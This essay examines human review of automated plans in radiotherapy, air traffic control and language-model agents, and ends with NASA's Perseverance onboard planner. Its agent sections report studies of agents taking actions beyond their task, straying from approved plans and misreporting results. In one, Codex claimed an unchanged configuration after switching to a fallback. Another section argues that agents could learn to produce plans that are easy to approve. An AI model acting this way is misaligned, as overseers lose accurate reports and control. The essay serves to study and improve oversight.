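Clinicians state their goals as doses to parts of a volume. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) used a prostate protocol that prescribes 60 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation). At least 98 per cent of the target must receive 57 Gy or more. No more than 3 per cent of the rectum may receive 60 Gy, which works like a hard limit, and the planner should try to keep this to 1 per cent, which works like an objective.

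The target is larger than the prostate because the organ shifts inside the body and staff cannot position a patient perfectly. The protocol adds a 6 mm margin on every side except the back, next to the rectum, where it adds 4 mm. Part of the prostate may miss its dose on a day when it has moved if the margin is too small, but too large a margin exposes the rectum to more radiation than necessary. A person enters the margin before planning starts, and the software treats it as fixed.

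### Two plans for a patient on the treatment couch

A patient usually comes back for many treatment sessions, and the bladder and bowel change shape between them. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the software revises the plan at each session. Shirai, Kishi and colleagues (2026), in *Development of CBCT-Guided Online Adaptive Radiotherapy*, reviewed 127 studies of this approach and described how one commercial system, Ethos, works:

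1. A scanner on the treatment machine takes an image of the patient's anatomy that day.
2. The software outlines organs such as the bladder and rectum. Staff correct the outlines, then review the target.
3. The software recalculates what the original plan would deliver to that day's anatomy. It also optimises a new plan.
4. Clinicians compare the two plans on a scorecard of doses and choose one.
5. A second program recalculates the chosen plan's dose, and another scan checks that the anatomy has not changed in the meantime.

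Correcting the outlines, planning and choosing typically take 15 to 30 minutes, with the patient on the couch throughout. Clinicians choose the new plan in about 90 to 95 per cent of sessions.

It is reasonable for clinicians to choose the new plan 95 per cent of the time, since only the new plan takes account of that day's anatomy. In a 2024 study, *Adaptive assessment based on fractional CBCT images for cervical cancer*, an average of 97.0 per cent of the target received the full dose under the new plans, compared with 89.6 per cent under the old ones. But in sessions 1, 5, 8 and 22, the old plan did no worse on one measure of dose to the tumour. Clinicians could reach a 95 per cent selection rate by comparing the plans carefully every time or by choosing the new one out of habit.

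A written rule makes the choice between plans easier to audit. *Adaptive-Driven CT Simulation-Free Soft Tissue Stereotactic Body Radiation Therapy*, a 2024 report on a single patient, describes a choice based on whether target coverage improved by at least 5 per cent and whether the plans violated clinical goals. One patient's results cannot show whether the rule improved treatment, but a later reviewer could check whether staff had followed it.

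Comparing the plans does not protect the patient from a mistake that both contain. In the workflow of *CBCT-Based Online Adaptive, Ultra-Hypofractionated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2025), an oncologist reviews the organ outlines, and the software then adds the margin without manual adjustment. If the oncologist accepts a wrong outline, the software optimises the new plan for the wrong volume, and the scorecard may still look excellent. The second dose calculation would probably also pass, because it only tests whether the dose is right for the plan.

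Hospitals look for such weak points with a failure mode and effects analysis. Staff list the ways each step could go wrong, then score each failure for how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how hard it would be to detect. Court and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of automated planning in which inadequate human review was one of the high-scoring failures.

The benefit to patients is also less certain than the dose figures suggest. Of the studies Shirai and colleagues included, only 12 reported patient outcomes in a form they could assess for quality, and only one of those was a randomised trial. Most were small, single-hospital studies.

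### Which plans oncologists preferred

Chris McIntosh and colleagues in Toronto tested machine-learned radiation plans for prostate cancer on 100 patients and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. The figures here come from a press release by the hospital network UHN, *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021). For each patient, the program found the most similar patients in a database of 99 earlier ones and inferred a plan from theirs. The patient's oncologist then compared this plan with one made by a radiation therapist, without knowing which was which.

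Oncologists judged 89 per cent of the machine's plans acceptable and preferred 72 per cent of them to the human plans. They chose the machine's plan less often when their choice would determine a patient's treatment, 61 per cent of the time compared with 83 per cent for patients who had already finished treatment.

Prejudice against machines is unlikely to explain the gap because the plans had no labels, although an experienced oncologist might have recognised a colleague's style. The two groups contained different patients, so differences between the cases may account for some of the gap. Tom Purdie, one of the study's leaders, suggests that physicians may judge differently when they feel that patient care is at stake. If so, a trial that uses past cases will overestimate how often staff accept a planner's work.

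The drop does not show which judgement was better, and the release reports no patient outcomes. Oncologists may have examined the plans more carefully when a patient was waiting, or they may have chosen what looked familiar. The release discloses that McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from a company for related technology. After the study, the hospital adopted machine-learned plans for most of its prostate patients. The software took about six months to build, and getting staff comfortable with the process took more than two years.

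Another test is whether a machine's plan falls within the range of plans that experts produce. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* (2025) reports that the workflow's plans did. This is reassuring, but experts vary so much that a plan can fall within their range and still be a poor choice for the patient.

### How many errors a plan check catches

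After a physician approves a plan, a medical physicist normally checks it before treatment. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* (2018) cites an estimate of about 270 steps between a patient's first consultation and treatment, around 100 of them in planning. The physicist has to move between several computer systems to find the information needed for the check.

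The American Association of Physicists in Medicine set up Task Group 275 to recommend what reviews of radiotherapy plans should cover, and the group's report appeared in January 2020. According to *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT*, the group surveyed the association's members, received 1,526 responses, and used a failure mode and effects analysis to decide which checks mattered most. It proposed 151 items to check in an initial plan for photon or electron treatment. Practice before the report was uneven. *AAPM task group report 275.S*, which describes the survey, cites a 2015 assessment in which 82 of 114 institutions reviewed initial plans.

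The association then published *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (2021), a minimum standard for clinics with different resources. It recommends several layers of review for high-risk items and assigns some of the work to staff other than physicists. *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy* (2022) notes that the task group wrote before automated planning became common.

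*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a 2023 review, cites a study in which experienced physicians met to check each other's plans and missed 45 per cent of the simulated errors. Detection seemed to depend on how long they spent on a plan and whether it came early or late in the session.

In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (2023), four of five radiation therapists caught every fault planted in a set of scans. The fifth described all the faults aloud and understood the danger, but got distracted and approved every scan. One physicist who reviewed organ outlines found half of the planted errors. A software bug then forced a restart with fewer plans, and the remaining physicists all missed the only error in those plans, a scan with missing slices. The therapist who approved every scan and the physicist who found half the errors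 both rated their confidence in using the tool at 5, the top score.

In the most detailed recent test, Court and colleagues had five physicists review 20 automated prostate radiotherapy plans, five of which contained a wrong prescription, a wrong margin or both. The wrong prescription was 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy, and the wrong margin was 3 mm on all sides. The physicists had the protocol with the correct values, but not the form on which the wrong values were entered.

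They caught 80 per cent of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. (The paper's text counts three wrong prescriptions and its table shows two, so the percentage is rough.) The results for margins were much worse. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Physicist | Wrong margins found, out of 4 | Correct margins flagged as wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 |
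| B | 4 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

Physicists D and E never commented on margins. Physicist A found every error, but only by flagging 18 of the 20 plans, which would hardly help a clinic find the faulty ones.

These errors matter because the faulty plans looked good, each meeting its target doses for the volume the software had been told to treat. When Court and colleagues drew the correct margin around the prostate, the median dose reaching 98 per cent of that volume was 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

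To help the reviewers, the researchers put "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the target's name for half of the plans, but this made no difference. They then added a reference outline 5 mm outside the tumour volume, which did not reduce the false alarms. In that last round, one physicist who had ignored margins started flagging them after learning that margins were an issue.

The physicists who checked margins either measured them by hand, which is hard on a small three-dimensional shape, or redrew them in another program. Different programs draw the same margin slightly differently, so a correct plan could look wrong. The test had five reviewers from one institution, and a quarter of the plans were faulty, far more than a clinic should see. The test shows that a competent physicist may not check a margin at all, but it is too small to give a reliable detection rate for physicists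 in general.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

An air traffic controller may have only seconds to review a plan. When two aircraft are going to pass too close, a decision aid can suggest a turn or a change of speed, which the controller accepts or rejects. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) tested whether controllers accept such advice more often when it matches their own way of solving the problem.

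Sixteen controllers in Ireland first solved 16 short traffic scenarios by hand. These were four basic scenarios, each rotated to four different angles, with new names for the entry and exit points. About two weeks later, the controllers worked through the scenarios again with what they thought was an automated adviser. Half of its advice came from the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half came from a colleague's different but workable solution. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

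Controllers accepted 75 per cent of their own solutions, rejecting 64 out of 256, and 57 per cent of their colleagues'. They also accepted 75 per cent of all advice in heavy traffic, compared with 57 per cent in light traffic. Westin suggests that busy controllers may not have evaluated the advice fully. But the heavy and light scenarios also contained different conflicts between aircraft, so traffic may not explain the whole difference.

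In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied what affects controllers' acceptance of automation, using 14 Swedish controllers. To test for a bias against machines, they told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a colleague and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, leaving too few rejections to reveal any difference. Two participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. In questionnaires, the group rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer, although the solutions were the same.

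Inconsistency is a better explanation. All 14 controllers solved the same conflict by hand four times, and whether a controller counted as consistent depended on what the researchers compared. A controller might always send one aircraft behind the other but vary which one to turn and in what direction. Seven controllers always sent one particular aircraft behind the other. When the researchers later asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody chose that arrangement and four chose the opposite. A person's past decision is therefore an imperfect guide to what that person will think best next time. Some of the advice in the Irish experiment was an average of a controller's repeated solutions rather than an exact copy, so in a few of the rejections the controllers may not have been contradicting themselves.

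In 2022, a larger experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden used machine learning to produce some of the advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, compared advice matched to the individual, advice matched to the group, and advice optimised without regard to anyone's preferences. Neither personal nor optimised advice consistently did better. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal advice, while in one Swedish scenario they agreed more with the personal advice.

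Explaining the advice did not make controllers accept more of it overall. The fullest explanation included the distance the advice would keep between the two aircraft. Controllers who preferred a different distance could then see the mismatch, and they generally responded less favourably. The researchers concluded that an explanation should help people make an informed decision, which will sometimes be to reject the advice.

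### Why acceptance is a poor measure of quality

In the Irish experiment, controllers rejected 43 per cent of their colleagues' solutions, although every solution was workable. The experienced Swedish controllers accepted almost all the advice they received, including some they disliked. In Toronto, support for the machine's plans fell by 22 percentage points once the choice affected treatment. An acceptance rate therefore depends not only on the plans but also on workload, personal habits, the stakes and people's willingness to overrule a machine.

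A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating, because the planner, the cases or the reviewers may have changed. Recording what reviewers alter gives more information than the rate alone. In the 2022 experiment, controllers could adjust the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. If reviewers keep making the same small correction, an engineer can see from these records what to fix, which yes-or-no answers would not show.

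To measure quality directly, an organisation can have independent experts judge a sample of plans against an agreed standard, without telling them whether the original reviewer accepted each one. The sample should include accepted plans, because those will contain the faults the reviewer missed.

### What happens to 1,000 plans

Suppose a planner produces 1,000 plans, of which 20 are faulty. A checker catches 80 per cent of the faulty plans and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones:

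- Faulty plans caught: 0.80 × 20 = 16
- Sound plans flagged: 0.05 × 980 = 49
- All flagged plans: 16 + 49 = 65

Only 16 of the 65 flagged plans, about a quarter, are actually faulty. The checker approves the other 935 plans, including four faulty ones. Review reduces the risk that an approved plan is faulty from one in 50 to about one in 234, but produces roughly three false alarms for every fault caught.

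The checker raises many false alarms mainly because most plans are sound, so a better planner makes its flags less reliable. If only two plans in 1,000 were faulty, the same checker would catch 1.6 of them on average and flag about 50 sound ones. Only 3 per cent of flags would then be correct, and staff might reasonably start to dismiss them.

This is one way automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can grow in a careful team. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would catch more faults, but they would also reject more sound plans. Physicist A is an extreme example. If 20 of the 1,000 plans had wrong margins, even physicist C, who raised the fewest false alarms of the three who checked margins, would flag about 388 plans, and only 5 per cent of those flags would be right.

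Overall accuracy can hide both problems. Someone who approves all 1,000 plans without opening them is right 98 per cent of the time. The checker in the example catches some faults but makes 53 mistakes, so is right only 94.7 per cent of the time. An organisation should therefore track missed faults and needless rejections separately.

The balance between missing errors and rejecting sound plans should depend on the harm each mistake does. A missed margin error can leave part of a tumour with too little radiation. Rejecting a sound new plan can harm the patient, who may get the old plan with lower coverage or lie on the couch for longer while the bladder fills. To reduce both kinds of mistake at once, reviewers need better information, such as an accurate measurement of the margin.

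### Designing the review

None of these studies compared reviewers who formed a judgement before seeing the machine's plan with reviewers who did so afterwards. Making a complete plan first may lead to needless rejections, since controllers turned down many workable solutions that differed from their own. It would also take far too long in radiotherapy. A reviewer can instead write down a few requirements, such as the prescribed dose, the margin and the dose limit for the rectum, then check the machine's plan against them. In the flood search, the operator might write "someone must watch the school roof until the boat arrives" before opening a proposed revision. This takes seconds and still allows the planner to meet the requirement in an unfamiliar way.

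A checklist would have prompted physicists D and E to look at the margins, but it would not have helped the other three measure them, which is a job for software. After the test, the participants proposed remedies and ranked them roughly by expected effectiveness. They put default margins for each institution first, an alert when somebody changes a default second, checklists below those, and warnings in the user guide last. The rankings are informed opinions, and Court and colleagues say the remedies still need testing.

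Checklists also take time. At ten seconds an item, all 151 of Task Group 275's checks would take 25 minutes, which is most or all of the time available for an adaptive session. Staff should complete the checks that do not depend on that day's anatomy before the patient arrives, and use the session to check the outlines, the doses and anything else that has changed. After finishing the list, they should spend a few minutes looking for other faults, because nobody can list every fault in advance. The physicists in the 2026 test also noticed that the software had not allowed for the density of an artificial hip.

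Adding a second reviewer changes the figures in the worked example, but the effect depends on the rule for combining their answers. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results are approximately as follows:

| Rule | Faulty plans caught, out of 20 | Sound plans flagged, out of 980 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Two reviewers, either can flag | 19 | 96 | 17% |
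| Two reviewers, both must flag | 13 | 2 | 84% |

Letting either reviewer stop a plan suits dangerous faults. If both must agree to stop it, more faults get through than with one reviewer working alone, so that rule suits only minor faults. Reviewers with the same training and the same screen often miss the same things, as the physicists did with the missing slices. The second reviewer should therefore start from different information, for example by comparing the plan with the original request form, and should see the first reviewer's verdict only after finishing the review.

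Giving reviewers more time helps only if they use it. The Irish controllers had 15 seconds to answer but usually took five or six. They took 4.7 seconds on average to accept advice and 6.9 to reject it, possibly because rejecting it meant finding another solution. Accepting is therefore the quicker choice for someone in a hurry, and the same pressure applies to anyone approving a software agent's actions. Rejecting a plan is easier when an alternative is ready. In adaptive radiotherapy, the alternative is the original plan, as long as its dose on that day's anatomy stays within the mandatory limits.

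The distracted therapist who described every fault and then approved every scan needed a different safeguard. Reviewers could record each fault in the software as they find it, and the software could block approval until someone has dealt with every entry.

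## Reviewing the plans of language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools that can, for example, search a website, edit a file or pay a bill. People who supervise these agents usually have less guidance for judging a plan than a physicist who reviews a radiotherapy plan and can compare it with a written protocol.

A language-model agent acts by calling tools. The model names a tool and supplies the details, then other software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. Many agents first write a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The plan is also part of this text, so it influences the agent but does not bind it. After any result, the agent can add a step, skip one or carry one out differently, and it might not update the list.

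Language-model agents' plans seldom contain weights or preconditions for a validator to check, and the agents in the Soteria tests could depart even from a verified plan.

### Four points of review

Suppose the flood command post asks an agent to book 20 hotel rooms for two nights, six of them step-free, for under £5,000. The agent proposes to list nearby hotels from their own websites, confirm the step-free rooms with each one, compare prices, book the cheapest hotel that qualifies and report back, and the operator approves this plan.

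The cheapest hotel's website then fails to load. The agent turns to a booking site, finds the words "lift available", treats that as confirmation and prepares to pay £4,600 for rooms that the hotel will not refund. The operator could review this work at four points, and each can miss the change:

| Review point | What the operator sees | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The intended steps | The switch to the booking site, which comes later |
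| Permission for each action | The next action, such as the payment | The skipped confirmation two steps earlier |
| Standing rules | Only the actions that a rule refers to the operator | The switch, if the rules let the agent read any website |
| Report at the end | The booking and the agent's summary | The missing confirmation, if the summary omits it |

Some systems combine several forms of oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent whose users can edit the plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and read a final summary. Three of the 12 people in the first study wanted the system to show more clearly how an updated plan differed from the previous one. Four wanted to be able to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for permission, instead of only accepting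 or refusing.

### What approving a plan settles

Experienced developers often treat a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, according to research cited by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. This trust may be reasonable for the first step. Li, Ning and Kong (2026) in *The Default Trap* gave agents tasks in which they could usefully look up two pieces of information, A and B, in either order. Two versions of each plan differed only in which came first.

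In 96 retail customer-service tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna looked up A first in 90.9 per cent of runs with the "A first" plan and 0.3 per cent with the "B first" plan. Without a plan, it looked up A first in 84.9 per cent of runs. Someone who tested the "A first" plan only by deleting it would see a drop of only six percentage points and might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores plans.

Without a plan, the agent's behaviour depended on the arbitrary order in which records were listed. In a second set of 20 retail tasks, A was the record at the top of the customer's list, and Luna chose it first 96.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the list, Luna never chose A first. If a plan leaves such a choice open, a reviewer who reads only the plan cannot foresee what the agent will choose.

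The plan's first step was also a poor guide to whether the agent would finish the job. In complete retail tasks, Luna succeeded in 36 of 45 runs without a plan, 35 with the "A first" plan and 34 with "B first". In airline tasks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the "A first" instruction every time but succeeded in only 12 of 39 runs, the same number as without a plan. One would not expect the order of two harmless look-ups to matter much, and the samples were too small to rule out useful gains or losses. Li and colleagues did not study human reviewers either, but their results suggest that an operator can infer little about how a task will end from seeing the agent begin as planned.

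Involving users in planning may not help them trust an agent appropriately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that it did not do so in a 2025 study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju.

### Permission by action, by model and by rule

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of giving an agent permission to act. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

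One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant. The third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

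| | Approve every action | Automated review first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for such actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving every action remained statistically significant, but the difference from automated review did not. Yan assigned the last participants only to the rules group, which weakens the randomisation, although earlier participants showed a similar pattern.

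Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". Most of the decisions were therefore postponed. In this group, 148 actions beyond the task ran, 133 of them because a person approved them at the time. Before the simulated day, participants had also said how they wanted the agent to handle some of the same actions. They later received 56 requests for actions to which they had answered "never", and approved 24 of them.

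The experiment does not show why people with rules approved more. They saw requests only for actions they had marked "ask", so the groups' approval rates cover slightly different choices. Actions that go beyond the task are not always harmful. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, and many users might welcome such a call. The blocking rate therefore partly measures whether participants agreed with Yan about the limits of the task. Reading private messages is a clearer case for refusal, yet 17 of the 23 people in the rules group who received that request approved it.

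The automated reviewer referred all seven actions that went beyond the task to the participants, so a person had approved every one that ran in that group. A live system might do worse, because the study used one set of decisions prepared in advance.

Applying rules to real tools introduces further errors. Yan had a language model sort 120 tools into categories by their names, descriptions and input formats. With simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that the rules should have blocked, and stopped 4 per cent that they should have allowed. It also did not look at the details of individual calls, so it could not tell a harmless use of a tool from a risky one.

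People who were asked to review every action approved 94 per cent of the necessary actions and 40 per cent of the others, or about 73 per cent of all requests, as calculated from the published results. Like the acceptance rates in hospitals and air traffic control, the overall figure is a poor measure of how well people review. Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ reliably between the groups, even though the rules group blocked less.

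### Reading the record afterwards

Eight of the 12 people in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. They would then have to judge its work from a trace, which is a record of its plan, actions and explanations, with screenshots.

The participants, all employees of a large technology company, supervised three tasks at once. Ordering a pizza went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and collecting tuna recipes went wrong in five of ten. Comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

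In a second study, 12 people, eight of them from the first, judged finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 per cent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The checklist also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Participants used each kind of summary on different tasks, which may explain some of these differences.

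People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. An outline of sensible steps can hide one that the agent carried out badly. In the hotel example, "checked for step-free rooms" would look fine on a flowchart even if the agent had done the check badly.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the published averages:

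| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface did not help people catch more wrong answers. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because people accepted two more right answers. People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, but with so few participants the true difference could be zero. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is also uncertain, but it is more worrying because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

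The checklist may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Like a plan validator, the checklist needs data from a source other than the agent, such as a message from the hotel, and should leave the item open without it. The new interface had a separate symbol for information the agent had not found, which could prevent the hotel mistake if the agent correctly recorded that the information was missing.

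### Finding the decisions that need a person

Few operators can read a whole trace. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) uses real coding sessions as test material. They averaged about 54,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest had more than 326,000. The paper proposes using software to find the few decisions that a person should check and link each one to its evidence.

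A program first groups entries in the trace into units consisting of a request, the agent's actions and its response. It keeps a link to each original entry and does not use a language model. A language model then reads the grouped evidence and looks for decisions to report. Sun and colleagues built this into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with three reviews:

- An ambiguity review takes place before the agent carries out a plan. It looks for important choices that the user has not specified.
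- An adjustment review compares what the agent did with the original plan, for example after a tool has failed. It looks for changes that need further checks, disclosure or approval.
- A result review checks whether the evidence supports the agent's conclusion. By default, ten tool calls or five minutes of work are enough to trigger it at the end of a response.

The agent must inspect evidence before it records a finding. For the last two reviews, a summary or a message that a command succeeded is not enough.

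In one trial, the plan was to find the best settings for a classifier, but it did not specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more. One setting raised accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent but cut recall from 100 to 33 per cent. Without the reviews, Codex chose accuracy and explained its assumption afterwards. With the reviews, it asked the user first, so a person could set the priority before the agent acted.

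In another trial, Codex was comparing a new search method with saved results on 24 problems when the usual way of running the program failed. It switched to a fallback that used one continuous stream of random numbers instead of a new stream for each problem, so the results were no longer directly comparable. Without the reviews, Codex disclosed the fallback but reported that the configuration and random seed were the same. With the reviews, it noticed the difference, told the user, corrected the program and reran the test, in which the new method still did better.

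Codex told the user about the main problem in all five trials with the reviews. However, the researchers ran each trial only once with the reviews and once without, so chance may explain some of the differences. Codex also did the reviews itself, so it might repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error.

In a larger test, eight language models looked for important decisions in 300 software examples. A third came from real sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did, and the models saw only what came before the objection. Every model cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often with the grouped evidence than with the raw trace, but even the best two did so in only 61 per cent of sessions.

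Sun and colleagues also tested three models for false alarms on 50 sessions that contained a decision worth reporting and 50 that did not. The last column of this table adds an assumption that one session in ten needs attention:

| Model, with grouped evidence | Sessions flagged that needed it | Sessions flagged that did not | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 11% |
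| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 27% |

Luna misses very little because it flags nearly everything, while GLM-5.3 flags less but misses almost half of what it should find. Better retrieval alone would not solve this, because in every failure that the researchers examined in the real sessions, the model had been given the relevant events and misjudged them. The researchers did not test whether the reviews helped human overseers make better decisions.

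### Whether reviewing wears out the reviewer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. An operator who delegates a task practises it less and gradually loses the skill needed to judge the result. Frequent approval requests also tire people, who then stop reading closely. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success when they train or adjust an agent, the agent may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, which makes careful reading even less common.

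Each step of the argument is plausible, but the paper contains no new experiment. Some of its evidence concerns people who used AI to write essays or answer questions, which differs from supervising an agent. Approvals from tired reviewers could feed back into training, but the paper presents no observed case of this.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They respond that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the work continues. To the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, they reply that these help, but that explanations still depend on the reader's attention and skill, and no display can replace a break or regular practice at the task.

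A more practical reply is that people should review less often and at better moments. Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this. They propose letting an agent act alone within set limits and batching reviews, so that it finishes a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, take enforced breaks and regularly do the task without AI.

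Yan's experiment partly tests the use of fewer, better-placed reviews. Automated review cut the number of requests from 18 to ten, seven of which concerned actions beyond the task. This did not make people more likely to refuse those actions. They approved 46 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent when they had to approve everything. A longer trial could give a different result, because participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes on average, probably too soon to develop the fatigue that fewer reviews are meant to prevent.

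The content of the request may matter as much as its timing. Yan's participants saw a plain description of each action, including any amount or recipient, but had to work out whether it fell within the task. For the hotel booking, a similar request would read "Pay £4,600 for 20 rooms". An adjustment review could add that the approved plan required six confirmed step-free rooms, that the hotel has not confirmed any, and that the payment is non-refundable. The operator could then call the hotel before paying. If the problem appeared only in the final report, the command post would have lost the money and still need rooms for six people.

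## A working example: the planners of the Perseverance rover

NASA's Perseverance rover has revised its own daily plans on Mars since 5 October 2023. A radio signal can take about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so its operators cannot approve each revision as it happens. Instead, they oversee each plan before it runs and after the results come back. The main accounts of the planner come from engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), who built it and operate the rover. The engineers are often frank about faults, but they have an interest in showing that the planner works, and they measured its results themselves.

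Perseverance's power source produces less energy than the rover uses just to stay awake, so the battery charges only while the rover sleeps, as Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien explain in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020). Earlier, operators sent a master sequence, a list of commands with fixed times. They could not predict exactly how long an activity would take, so they allowed extra time. On the older Curiosity rover, activities took on average 28 per cent less time than predicted, and a rover that finished early could stay awake with nothing to do.

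Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Ground Software*, give an example in which scientific observations start at 11:54 and a drive starts at 13:12. The observations should take 53 minutes, so the rover would normally wait 25 minutes before driving. With the onboard planner, operators specify that the observations may run between 11:30 and 13:30 and that the drive must follow them, and the rover works out the times.

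### What the planner decides and what people fix

| | The ground team fixes | The planner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | What each one does, and whether it is mandatory or optional | Whether an optional activity fits |
| Timing | The permitted start times and any required order | The start time, and the order where the team has left it open |
| Heating | Which parts need heating, with tables of expected heating times | When to heat them and for how long |
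| Sleep | The lowest permitted battery charge | When to sleep and wake |
| Radio contact | The communication periods | Nothing, since it has to work around them |

The rover's planner finds room for the highest-priority activities first, instead of adding up weighted scores as the planner in the flood search does. The ground software sets the priorities by rules of thumb and then adjusts them. People settle the larger trade-offs earlier, in meetings where geologists who want to reach a rock negotiate with the engineers responsible for driving there safely.

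The planner also has no direct control over the rover's instruments or motors. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that it starts command sequences that people have written, and that separate software monitors power, temperature and battery charge. These monitors already protected the rover from human command errors. Other checks prevent the planner from putting the rover to sleep during a communication period.

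### One revision, step by step

Suppose the observations in Connell and colleagues' example start at 11:30 and finish at 12:05, 18 minutes early. The rover can respond in two ways. A program called the plan controller, which runs about once a second, can start the drive at once if the wheel motors are warm and nothing else prevents it. If the observations ended early enough to pass a set threshold, the rover also calculates a new schedule:

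1. The scheduler takes the remaining activities in order of priority.
2. For each one, it finds the times that satisfy every constraint, such as the permitted start times and the need for the robotic arm.
3. It checks whether the rover can be awake, warm and sufficiently charged at one of those times.
4. It places the activity there and goes on to the next. If no time works, it leaves the activity out.

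The scheduler never moves an activity after placing it. Suppose two activities each need the arm for an hour. The one with the higher priority can start at any time from 10:00 to 13:00, and the scheduler puts it at 10:00. The other must start by 10:30, so it no longer fits, although both would have fitted in the opposite order. Operators can prevent this by changing the priorities or by setting the first activity's earliest start to 11:00.

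A scheduler that moved activities around could find more solutions but would take longer. The rover's processor runs at 133 MHz and handles about 90 tasks. Gaines reports an average of six seconds per scheduling cycle. During a cycle, the scheduler cannot set new activities to start in the next few moments, because those start times might pass before it finishes.

The controller can then start an activity early, or delay it if, for example, a motor is still cold. If the delay becomes too long, the controller cancels that start and the scheduler looks for another time. A failed activity, waking from sleep and an hourly timer also trigger new cycles.

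Reich and Chien (2025) report in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* 5 to 55 scheduling cycles per Martian day, or sol, with an average of about 16. A cycle may change the schedule only slightly, but the controller also shifts start times between cycles. If each round trip to Earth for approval took 40 minutes, approving 16 schedules would take more than ten hours. The team therefore approves the limits in advance and lets the rover choose within them.

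### Turning intentions into constraints

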